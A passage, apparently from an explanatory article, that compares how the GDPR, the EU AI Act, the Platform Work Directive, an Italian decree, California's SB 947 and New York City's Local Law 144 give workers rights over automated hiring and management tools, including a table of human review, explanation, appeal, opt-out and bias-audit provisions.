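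Many tools may also fall outside the law, because it covers only those that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A firm that gives a CV score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% could argue that the law doesn't apply, even if a low score keeps many people from reaching the interview. As with "primarily relies" in California, usually only the employer knows how much weight it gave the score.

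The table matches each law to the forms of control people want. A dash means the provisions described here give no such right.

| Law | Human decision | Explanation | Appeal | Opt-out | Bias audit | Does it cover hiring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, with exceptions | Information about the logic of automated decisions | Yes, when the employer automates on the basis of a contract or consent | – | – | Yes |
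| AI Act (oversight duties from December 2027) | Someone must be able to override the system | Yes, for certain decisions | – | – | – | Yes |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes, for restricting, suspending or closing accounts | Yes | Yes, with a reply within two weeks | – | Evaluation at least every two years, not independent | Only information and limits on data |
| Italy's Decree 179/2026 | Yes, for dismissal | – | – | – | – | No |
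| California's SB 947 (from July 2027) | Corroboration, for discipline and dismissal based primarily on software | A description of the employee's own data | – | – | – | No |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | – | Notice that the employer uses a tool | – | Candidates can ask, but the employer can refuse | Yes, every year | Yes |
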